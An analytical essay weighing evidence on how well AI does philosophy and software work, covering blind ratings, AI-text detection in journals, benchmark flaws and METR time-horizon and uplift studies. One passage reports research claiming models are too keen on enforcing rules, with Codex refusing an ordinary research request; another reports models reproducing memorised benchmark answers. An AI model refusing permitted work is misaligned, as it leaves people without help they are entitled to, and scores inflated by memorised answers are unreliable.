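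The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, fully accepts the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why, but finds it strange that institutions spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay limited in other ways. The case for human understanding can survive that objection if it rests on what understanding does for the person who has it, rather than on machines never explaining their results well.

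### Who answers for the decision

Another argument for keeping experts is that someone has to answer to the people affected by decisions such as how to design a bridge or whether to stop a patient's treatment, and no court can send a language model to prison. Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, compares AI with a human assistant. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes his principle that, other things equal, writers may ask a language model to do whatever they could acceptably ask a person to do. An author who uses a human assistant can't blame the assistant for a published error, and van Oosterum thinks the same is true of an author who uses AI.

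The comparison shows that the person in charge remains responsible, but not that this person must be an expert. A restaurant owner is responsible for food poisoning even if she can't cook. She can hire and fire staff and close the kitchen, and the threat of a lawsuit gives her a reason to use that authority carefully. If people only want someone who will compensate them and has a reason to be careful, that person needs authority but not expertise. A careful owner might even choose a machine over a cook if the machine made fewer customers sick.

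People often want an explanation too. A patient whom a hospital has refused a treatment may ask why, and then say that her case is different because she reacted badly to the usual drug. To answer her, the official has to see whether the difference matters, which is the ability Eleanor lacked with the steak. If he puts every reply to a machine and reads out the result, the patient might as well talk to the machine. Park Han-woo, a dean at Yeungnam University in South Korea, asks for this fuller kind of responsibility in an interview for *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the medallists' declaration. He wants researchers to be able to explain and verify an AI's choices and judgements and to answer for the results, which they can't do on authority alone.

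Taking responsibility for work requires narrower expertise than doing it unaided. An engineer responsible for a payment system should be able to tell a regulator why a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice, and to notice when a proposed change would break that protection, but she doesn't have to write the code herself. The argument from responsibility doesn't show whether anyone can learn this much without having written such systems for years.

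In some moral decisions, authority matters more than expertise. An adult may refuse an operation even if a panel of ethicists would choose better, because it is her body. A parliament may raise a tax that most economists dislike, because voters elected it. A machine that gave excellent moral advice would not acquire the right to make either decision. This argument strongly supports human control over such decisions, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the people in control must be good at moral philosophy. An official who decides for other people, however, owes them reasons and needs enough understanding to explain the decision.

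### Whether anyone will pay

A person can have good reasons to value understanding that give nobody else a reason to pay for it. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods*, whether human making matters depends on how people assign value. A market is only one way of doing that. In *A note on the threat to art from AI*, Bertram (2026) was at first comforted by the thought that the value of art lies partly in the process of making it. When he looks at Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, he sees the result of a person's intention and struggle, which no pretty object from an AI could be.

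Bertram then cites Karl Marx's contrast between Milton and the hack writer who turns out books to a publisher's order. Marx said that Milton produced *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm produces silk, because it was in his nature, and later sold it for five pounds. If the value is in the making, Milton has a reason to go on writing even when a machine can write as well, but the hack loses his job unless readers care who wrote the book. Most programmers work to order, and so to some extent does a philosopher whose university expects two papers a year.

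Jason Polak made a similar objection in a comment on Lederman's essay. Lederman had written that nobody gave up the high jump after the invention of flight. Polak answered that people watch the high jump to see a human jump, whereas in intellectual work they care about the final product. Lederman replied that people might come to value intellectual work differently. They might, but a philosopher looking for a job can't rely on it.

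Lederman's optimism also assumes the best case, in which machines meet everybody's needs. When another commenter worried that people might struggle to afford food, Lederman agreed that the practical question of how to distribute the gains is more important. Philosophers wouldn't need salaries in his best case, but they need them now. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Daniel Susskind, who both think that paid work gives people a significant sense of meaning. If they are right, a programmer who loses her job but still studies compilers for pleasure keeps her understanding but loses some of the meaning she got from being paid to use it.

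Of these arguments, the one from responsibility gives employers the most reason to pay for human expertise, because a law can require a qualified person to approve a bridge or a medical decision. If the law requires that person to explain the decision and respond to objections, employers need someone who understands the work, but if it requires only a signature, they can hire the cheapest person allowed to sign.

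## How well AI does philosophy: the tests so far

People who think human understanding keeps its value can accept that machines may one day do philosophy as well as humans. To find out how close machines are, researchers have used *blind tests*, in which the judges don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In principle, this keeps the judges' opinions about AI from affecting their verdicts. But philosophy has no agreed standard of quality, so a blind test can show only what a particular group of readers thought.

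### Imitating Daniel Dennett

In a 2023 study, Schwitzgebel and two colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked the real Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best. For each question, they showed readers all five answers and asked which was Dennett's.

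Participants had to pick Dennett's answer out of five, the other four written by the machine, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett to be right at least 80% of the time, but 25 experts averaged about 51%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants were close to chance.

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how language models are changing research, treats this result as a sign that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, particularly for readers who aren't specialists. The result is better evidence that GPT-3 could imitate Dennett's style. He published for more than 50 years and often returned to the same themes, so a model trained on his books could write a plausible paragraph on free will by reusing things he had already said. The researchers who ran the test warned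 that such tests mean little when the texts are short and simple, and they weren't trying to build a model that could write publishable articles.

Philosophers who tried models as working partners in 2024 were disappointed. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, an interview study by Ye, Moore and colleagues, traced their complaints about neutral, passive answers to the models' lack of initiative and of a stable self with a memory and consistent beliefs. Unlike a colleague, the chatbots of the time didn't remember what a philosopher had argued the week before or raise the objection the philosopher hoped to avoid. But the interviews were about whether models were useful in conversation, and a philosopher could find a model dull to talk to and still think its essays good.

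Opinions were more divided by the end of that year. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), readers tested the title's claim with brainteasers. Rob Hughes posted a transcript in which OpenAI's o1 struggled with variations on classic puzzles. Another reader pointed out that o1 had already solved a boat puzzle that Hughes had implied it would fail. A third complained that developers fix whichever failures go viral, so only new puzzles from outside the training data give a fair test. Brainteasers have little to do with philosophy, but the same problem affects tests of philosophy, since a good answer to a standard essay question about Kant may only show that the model has seen many good answers to it.

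### Three years of blind ratings

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, partly avoided this problem by using questions that their participants wrote. This is the study of 16 philosophy scholars whose interviews and blind ratings seemed to conflict. Each year from 2023 to 2025, every participant proposed at least two questions that they thought would best separate a person from a machine. The group reviewed them and settled on a questionnaire with six kinds of task:

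- defining concepts
- building and criticising arguments
- interpreting historical texts
- applying theories to practical cases and thought experiments
- defending or revising a position in dialogue
- reflecting on the value and limits of philosophy

Eleven other philosophers, all professors, each answered one question chosen at random. A leading OpenAI model answered every question. The researchers used GPT-3.5 in the first year, GPT-4 in the second and GPT-4.5 in the third. They removed the names and mixed the answers, and the participants scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities that the participants had chosen themselves.

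In 2023, the professors averaged 3.45 and the model 2.85. A year later the professors were barely ahead, at 3.82 to 3.75. In 2025, GPT-4.5 averaged 4.35 and the professors 3.91. The model was ahead on every quality that year:

| Quality | GPT-4.5 | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Argumentative rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Philosophical depth | 4.1 | 3.7 |
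| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The 2025 paper doesn't break these scores down by kind of task, so we can't tell from them whether the model was better at defining a concept than at defending a position. Participants interviewed for the study thought it was. An undergraduate said that it built syllogisms and spotted fallacies more accurately and consistently than some students. A master's student challenged the model's argument for free will and found that it returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory "to pad the word count".

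The comparison with professors is weaker than it looks in the table. The model answered every question, but each professor answered only one, so the two averages cover different sets of questions. Because the questions were chosen at random, a specialist in aesthetics could have received one on logic. Everyone in the study received 40 yuan a year, or about six dollars, which gave them little reason to spend long on an answer. A professor's best work in their own field might have scored much higher.

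Only four of the 16 raters in 2023 were professors, three were undergraduates, and their average age was under 28. Less experienced readers may give more credit for clear, well-organised prose, which language models produce easily. But the raters themselves chose depth and originality as criteria, and the model scored higher on those too.

Some of the gaps are small for so few raters. The paper's text implies that 12 raters were left in 2025, but its table of participants shows 14. With 13 raters, the lead of 0.2 in originality would disappear if three of them had scored the professors' answers one point higher on average. Meng and colleagues don't report how much the raters disagreed, and they describe the statistical analysis as ongoing. The paper also charts how long people, AI and the two together took to complete tasks, but its description of the method mentions no such experiment, which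 is a reason for caution about the other numbers.

The trend is more convincing than the final scores. The professors' average rose by almost half a point in three years, although the same 11 people wrote the answers. The raters may have become more generous, or the questions may have become easier to answer well. Either change should raise both sides' scores, so the gap between them is the fairest comparison. The professors led by 0.60, then by 0.07, and then trailed the model by 0.44. GPT-4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and according to *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), newer models are generally better than older ones at judging philosophical arguments too.

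### Did the philosophers move the goalposts?

As the participants got to know AI better, they denied more firmly that it could really do philosophy. Weinberg half-jokingly suggested that they might be moving the goalposts, but also gave the researchers' kinder explanation, which is that the study made the participants think harder about the parts of philosophy they considered essentially human, such as embodied experience and the willingness to question one's own concepts.

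The order of events counts against the less kind explanation. Each year's interviews came before that year's ratings, so when the participants gave their 2025 interviews, they had last scored a model in 2024, and it had come out slightly behind the professors. The published procedure also doesn't include telling them the scores. They can't have been reacting to a blind test that AI had won, though they may have been reacting to what they saw when they used AI.

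The participants' main objection, that AI lacks understanding, wasn't new. In 2023, a professor of aesthetics said he had seen ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024, several participants were using it to collect definitions or find literature, but one said it supplied material and "not thought". In 2025, a professor of metaphysics asked whether a system that could analyse Kant's idea of the thing-in-itself could feel cut off from it, as people do when life frustrates them. Over those years, the participants conceded that AI was useful, but their objection became more detailed.

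The participants' judgments of originality are harder to explain this way. In the interviews, they described the model's new ideas as splicing concepts that don't often appear together. Yet when they didn't know who had written the answers, the group rated the model's slightly higher for originality than the professors'. They may have used the word in two senses, since a short answer can combine ideas in an unusual way without developing the longer line of thought they wanted. Or they may have expected less of the model when they knew it was a machine.

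The master's student who had argued with the model about free will proposed a criterion that could help decide between these explanations. The student said that a profound answer questions the premises of the question, whereas the model works within whatever framework the question gives it. Unlike embodied experience, a reader can look for this in an anonymous text. If the group added it to their list and the best current models did worse on it than the professors, the participants' boundary would mark a real difference between the texts. If the models did better and the participants then replaced the criterion, the charge of moving the goalposts would be fair.

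### Judges who guess the author

Readers can still try to guess who wrote something after the names are removed. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), which Google DeepMind lists among its publications, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri asked people to read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and others by language models. Participants guessed the source of each justification and said how much they agreed with it.

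In a study by Garcia and colleagues, participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each moral justification. They did better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time. Overall, they didn't prefer the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they favoured the AI's. But they agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. Length, typing errors, first-person pronouns and cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" affected both their guesses and their agreement. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, and the researchers suggest that they may have expected it from AI.

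A bias like this could affect a blind rating. Suppose readers take half a point off any text that they think a machine wrote, and that they guess the source correctly 70% of the time. The machine's texts then lose half a point 70% of the time, or 0.35 points on average. The human texts lose it 30% of the time, or 0.15 points. The machine ends up 0.2 points worse off for a reason that has nothing to do with quality. In general, if *d* is the share of correct guesses and *m* is the deduction, the unfair penalty is

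(2*d* − 1) × *m*

This bias disappears only when readers can do no better than chance. If the philosophers in Meng and colleagues' study shared it, their scores understate how good they found the model's answers.

The cause could also run the other way. Someone who finds a justification unconvincing might conclude that a machine wrote it, which would produce the same correlation between belief and agreement without any prejudice. Researchers could separate the two explanations by labelling texts "human" or "AI" at random and checking whether the label alone changed people's agreement.

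Some preference for human authors may also be reasonable. Schwitzgebel argues on Daily Nous for giving experts' writing more attention than a language model's, even if the text is exactly the same. That is a reason to spend more time on the expert's article, but not a reason for judges in a blind test, who are supposed to read both texts carefully, to mark identical paragraphs differently.

### Philosophers who use the strongest models

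Philosophers' own experience with AI covers longer and more varied work than any of these experiments, but it has no control group, and their conclusions differ. Weisberg, who gave the 95% estimate, thinks a little guidance is enough. Strohmaier accepts the sceptics' observation that a model asked for a paper either produces something underwhelming or needs so much help that using it may not be worth the trouble. The two may have different standards, or Weisberg may be unusually good at guiding a model.

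In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar recalls that when he first received funding to study AI and moral skill in 2019, AI systems were so bad that even minimal moral competence seemed a hopeless aim. He now thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. He invites sceptics to try a favourite thought experiment or a personal dilemma on a model with its reasoning mode switched on, and expects they will get a more sensible answer than most people would give.

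He measures competence by whether a model can recognise and understand the reasons that bear on a case, not by whether it reaches the correct verdict, because people in a free society reasonably disagree about deep moral questions. He separates this ability from acting on those reasons, since someone may know what they should do and not do it.

Comparing a model with the median person is a weak test of expertise, because most people have never studied moral philosophy. The result is also compatible with Lazar's remark that AI can write a superficially plausible paper from a single prompt. A model could discuss a dilemma more carefully than most people and still have nothing to add to the literature on it.

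Experiments by Lazar and his colleagues in 2025 suggest that the weakness might be in picking out the relevant facts of a case. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five parts of moral reasoning: picking out the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information was missing. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details.

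Philosophers' examples usually leave out irrelevant details. Students in a seminar might discuss whether to lie to a dying friend who asks about his son. A nurse on a hospital ward might have 20 pages of notes, with only one line mentioning that the patient once asked his family never to hide anything from him. A model that handles the seminar question well might miss that line. The models in the experiment are no longer the strongest, so this result may not hold for current ones, but it is a good reason to test them on messy cases as well as tidy ones.

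Lazar's group also argues that training models to obey the rules that apply to them has made them far too keen on making users obey rules, even unjust or absurd ones. While preparing that research, Lazar wanted to find people who had asked on internet forums for ways around such rules. OpenAI's coding agent Codex refused to help. Claude was reluctant but explained why, and was reassured when he answered its concerns. A model that always sides with the rule isn't considering whether people should obey unjust laws, which is one of the oldest questions in political philosophy.

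Models also seem to be poor substitutes for a range of philosophers. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, studied *silicon sampling*, in which researchers give a model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would. They found that models imitating philosophers overstate how much specialists agree with one another. This is a problem for anyone using AI to work out which positions could survive the objections to them. If ten simulated specialists in free will all accept an argument that four of the real ones reject, the user won't hear why those four reject it.

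### How much published philosophy contains AI text

Journals already publish a fair amount of text written or revised by AI. Noichl's estimate of 12% for 2026 comes from MELD, an open-source detector. MELD is a language model trained on texts of known origin. It represents each token of a paper as a list of 48 numbers and compares it with reference lists, some for families of AI models and some for human writers. Tokens closer to the AI references than to the human ones get a higher AI score.

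MELD's user has to decide how high a score counts as AI writing. Noichl treated papers from 2021 and 2022 as human-written, because ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of that material. In its developers' own tests, MELD catches 99.7% of AI texts at a setting this strict.

These two rates make it possible to correct the estimate for the detector's mistakes. If *p* is the true share of AI text, *d* the share of AI text that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human text that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

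*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

With 12% flagged, a detection rate of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share comes to about 11%. But Noichl suspects that MELD is worse at detecting text from the newest models than the commercial detector Pangram, which he didn't use because it would have cost about five dollars a paper. If MELD caught only 70% of AI text in philosophy papers, the true share would be about 16%.

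Noichl's chart shows the share of text above the threshold, not the share of papers. About 12% of the text would come from AI if every philosopher used it for one paragraph in eight, or if one philosopher in eight used it to write everything. Every paper would contain AI text in the first case, but not in the second. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) quotes a looser version of the estimate, in which 12% of published philosophy involves some AI assistance, and adds that the number depends on the detector and the threshold.

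Noichl counted any text that seemed to have gone through a model, including text that a person wrote and a model translated or polished. Students seem to use AI partly for help with English. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports research by Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang on nearly all recent American PhD graduates in science and engineering. They found AI writing in no dissertations from before 2023 and in 29% of those from 2026, more often among students from non-English-speaking backgrounds. A Portuguese-speaking philosopher who has Claude correct her English would count towards Noichl's total, even if the arguments are her own.

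His sample isn't a cross-section of the journals either. He collected 568 papers directly from two respected free journals, *Ergo* and *Philosophers' Imprint*, so at least 95% of the 11,954 published papers must have come from archives where philosophers upload copies of their work. Philosophers who do that may use AI more or less than those who don't. For 2026, the service that supplied most of the archive papers had only about a third of the records available.

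The estimate is good evidence that referees and editors now regularly accept papers with AI text in them. It doesn't show how often a model supplied the ideas, and readers often can't tell from the papers. In an article Weinberg linked to in November, Amos Wollen says that some authors in philosophy journals aren't disclosing their use of AI and should. Noichl also finds that AI-generated content is increasingly clogging the archives for unpublished papers, so referees may never see much of what models write.

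### One article and two contests

Goldstein's August article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* is the clearest case of a leading journal accepting philosophy that a model mostly wrote. Goldstein supplied the thesis and corrections, so the article is little evidence of how Claude would have done without them. It is also only one success, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many similar attempts failed.

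Thornley and Goodsell's AI Philosophy Competition should produce a larger set of examples. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could guide it, and entrants had to report how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Branden Fitelson and Cian Dorr. The winner gets 3,000 dollars, and a separate pool of 5,000 dollars rewards creative methods. Forethought Research is funding the competition, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

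Autonomous agents could also enter, as long as a human custodian gave a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026) describes an email from an agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words but was having trouble with the custodian rule. The organisers don't treat the custodian as the author, so an essay can win even if no person came up with its ideas.

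The methodology reports may be the most useful part of the competition, because they should show how much of the work people did. If a winning essay took one prompt, that would be strong evidence that AI can replace experts, whereas if a philosopher spent three weeks choosing between drafts, that would be evidence that experts and AI complement each other. One reader of the announcement expected the best methods to be patches for weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix anyway, rather than general ways to make models better at philosophy.

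Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) praises the judges but notes that they lean towards fairly technical areas, where language models might do better. This fits Strohmaier's view that formal areas are the most promising for AI. If an essay in formal epistemology wins, that will be weak evidence of how well AI would do on Descartes or political freedom.

The size of the competition also affects what we can conclude from an excellent winner. Suppose only one AI essay in 50 is excellent. With 100 independent entries, the chance that at least one is excellent would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%. An excellent winner would show that AI with some guidance can produce excellent philosophy, but a panel of experts would have to read 100 essays to find it. The judges also know that AI wrote most of every essay, so they can compare the entries only with one another and with human work they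 remember. If they share the bias Garcia and colleagues found, they may mark every entry down.

The Marc Sanders Foundation's pilot prize in philosophy of mind comes closer to a blind comparison. According to Weinberg, entrants can choose whether to use AI, and they must remove anything that would reveal whether a model helped them or which one it was. The judges could therefore read essays written with and without AI, not knowing which were which. Entrants can also choose whether to report their essay as human-only or AI-assisted, so the foundation could later publish how each group did. But philosophers who don't use AI can enter the foundation's traditional prize in the same subject, and if most of them do, the new prize will have few purely human essays to compare with the rest.

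## How well AI does software work: the tests so far

Researchers have many more measurements of AI's coding than of its philosophy, because they can run a program to see whether it works. Some of these measurements come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which show what a model can do alone on work that somebody chose and described in advance. To find out whether AI makes programmers faster, researchers have to run experiments on programmers. AI companies' own records show how much human help the models need in ordinary work, though the companies choose which records to publish.

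### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

From August 2024, AI companies mostly measured coding ability with a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, and has to write its own fix. A scoring program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the change solves the problem, and others check that it broke nothing else.

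OpenAI created this version of the benchmark but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task was to make a diagram-drawing program read a certain kind of note in the code. The hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a model that wrote a good function under another name failed.

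The 59.4% applies only to the problems the audit covered, which were all hard for o3. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a better model had hardly any room to score higher.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers, because the 12 projects are public and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems and their solutions. All three reproduced details of some of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an option with a particular name, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from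 the project's release notes.

The faulty tests lowered scores and the remembered answers raised them, so the 80.9% score is hard to interpret. Even a fair test of whether code works would miss much of what maintainers care about. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions.

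### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the criteria for an acceptable solution. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainers would refuse outright any change that failed them, and a solution that fails even one scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted score that also covers things like style and the quality of the tests the model wrote.

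Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and it has 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which means doing what a good programmer would infer from the request and the existing code. Suppose a customer reports that a shop's website rejects postcodes typed in lower case, and the phone app has the same bug in separate code. A programmer who fixes only the website has followed the request, but a careful maintainer would send the change back.

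| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

These four models' scores spanned seven points on the older version and span 19 on the new one. The weaker models may be worse at inferring what people want, or they may struggle with the larger changes. Cognition altered both parts of the test at once, so the results can't distinguish these explanations. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest in the comparison.

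That figure doesn't mean that a maintainer would accept 49.1% of Fable's changes. If *p* is the share of solutions that clear every blocker, and *q* is the average score of those solutions, the overall score is

*p* × *q*

Since *q* can't exceed 1, Fable 5.2 must have cleared the blockers on at least 49.1% of its attempts. If the solutions that passed scored 85% on average, it cleared them on about 58%. Good human programmers wouldn't necessarily score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle mistakes in the accepted version.

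The same kind of model does very well when the task has a clear measure of success. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took the code behind 48 computer science papers, deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution, and asked agents to write a replacement that beat the original. The agents had five hours and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48, though it scored less than half marks on maintaining existing software. A model may have read the papers during training, but copying the published method wouldn't be enough to beat it.

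### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it, not how long the model works on it.

METR begins by timing people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. In the original study they had at most eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR paid them extra for speed or success. METR then runs the model six times on every task, and a program scores each attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains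 the last step, which is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of 40 hours, and suppose *k* is 1. It would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 10 hours and on a third of those that take 80 hours.

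By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 5 hours and 20 minutes. The newest estimates come from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold.

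The estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but it still has to guess how long many of them would take a person. Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

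The growth is still real, since even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval matches the estimate for the model before it. It is less clear what the horizon means for ordinary work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, a program can score the results, and the people METR times have never seen the code before. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Somebody who has maintained a payment system for years might need only two days for a task on it that would take a freelancer 40 hours.

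Records from inside the AI companies suggest that the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts the models' general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons and compares these with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with a converted horizon of 33 hours might therefore manage only a one-hour task at OpenAI. Part of the difference may come from Naam's conversion, which METR didn't make, and the two companies' ways of measuring task length may differ from METR's. But METR has found the same tendency in its own research, where agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result.

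The November update also included some work that wasn't scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its own staff rate them. The staff considered none of them useful. Designing tests is part of their expertise, so they were well placed to judge, though people may also be stricter about work that could replace their own.

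### Experiments on programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers brought 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet even after finishing, they estimated that it had made them about 20% faster.

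Critics of AI coding still quote the 19% slowdown, but it was measured with the tools of early 2025. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour. The result doesn't show how the same developers would do with a model that has a horizon of a work week. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up matters more now, because that error came from their own judgment, not from the tools. They were experienced and had just done the work, so their mistake is a reason for caution about anyone who reports feeling twice as fast.

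METR reported in February 2026 that it had trouble repeating the trial with later tools, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The true saving is 35%, but if she brings only the first half to the experiment, the researchers will measure 10%.

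METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same machine-learning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

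This is good evidence that a better model makes people faster at this kind of task. Anthropic released the two models only a few months apart. The evidence can't show how much faster the participants were than they would have been without AI, or whether Fable 5 would have done just as well alone. The task also has an unusually clear goal, because anyone can time a script.

### What the AI companies report about their own work

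AI companies have the best models and staff who know how to use them. They also have a reason to exaggerate, so Google DeepMind's October report is interesting for the limits it describes. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the technology news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the AI or contribute to the work. DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own progress.

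The 88% includes any steering by an engineer, from telling the agent to use the existing discount list to rewriting half of its code. Only about one change in eight went from request to finished code without any steering. The share of steered changes may be lower at a company with better coding models, as Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%.

Anthropic let METR look inside the company for 11 weeks between August and October to study internal performance data and staff surveys and interview about 15 employees. Lorica's summary of the result, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), says that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on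 the benchmark analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. If Anthropic had wanted only to impress customers, it would have rounded up, but it also had reason to play the number down, because a doubling would strengthen calls for governments to slow the company down.

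A twofold gain in research is also far short of full automation. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger Anthropic model related to Fable 5.2, before its release. In its summary, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

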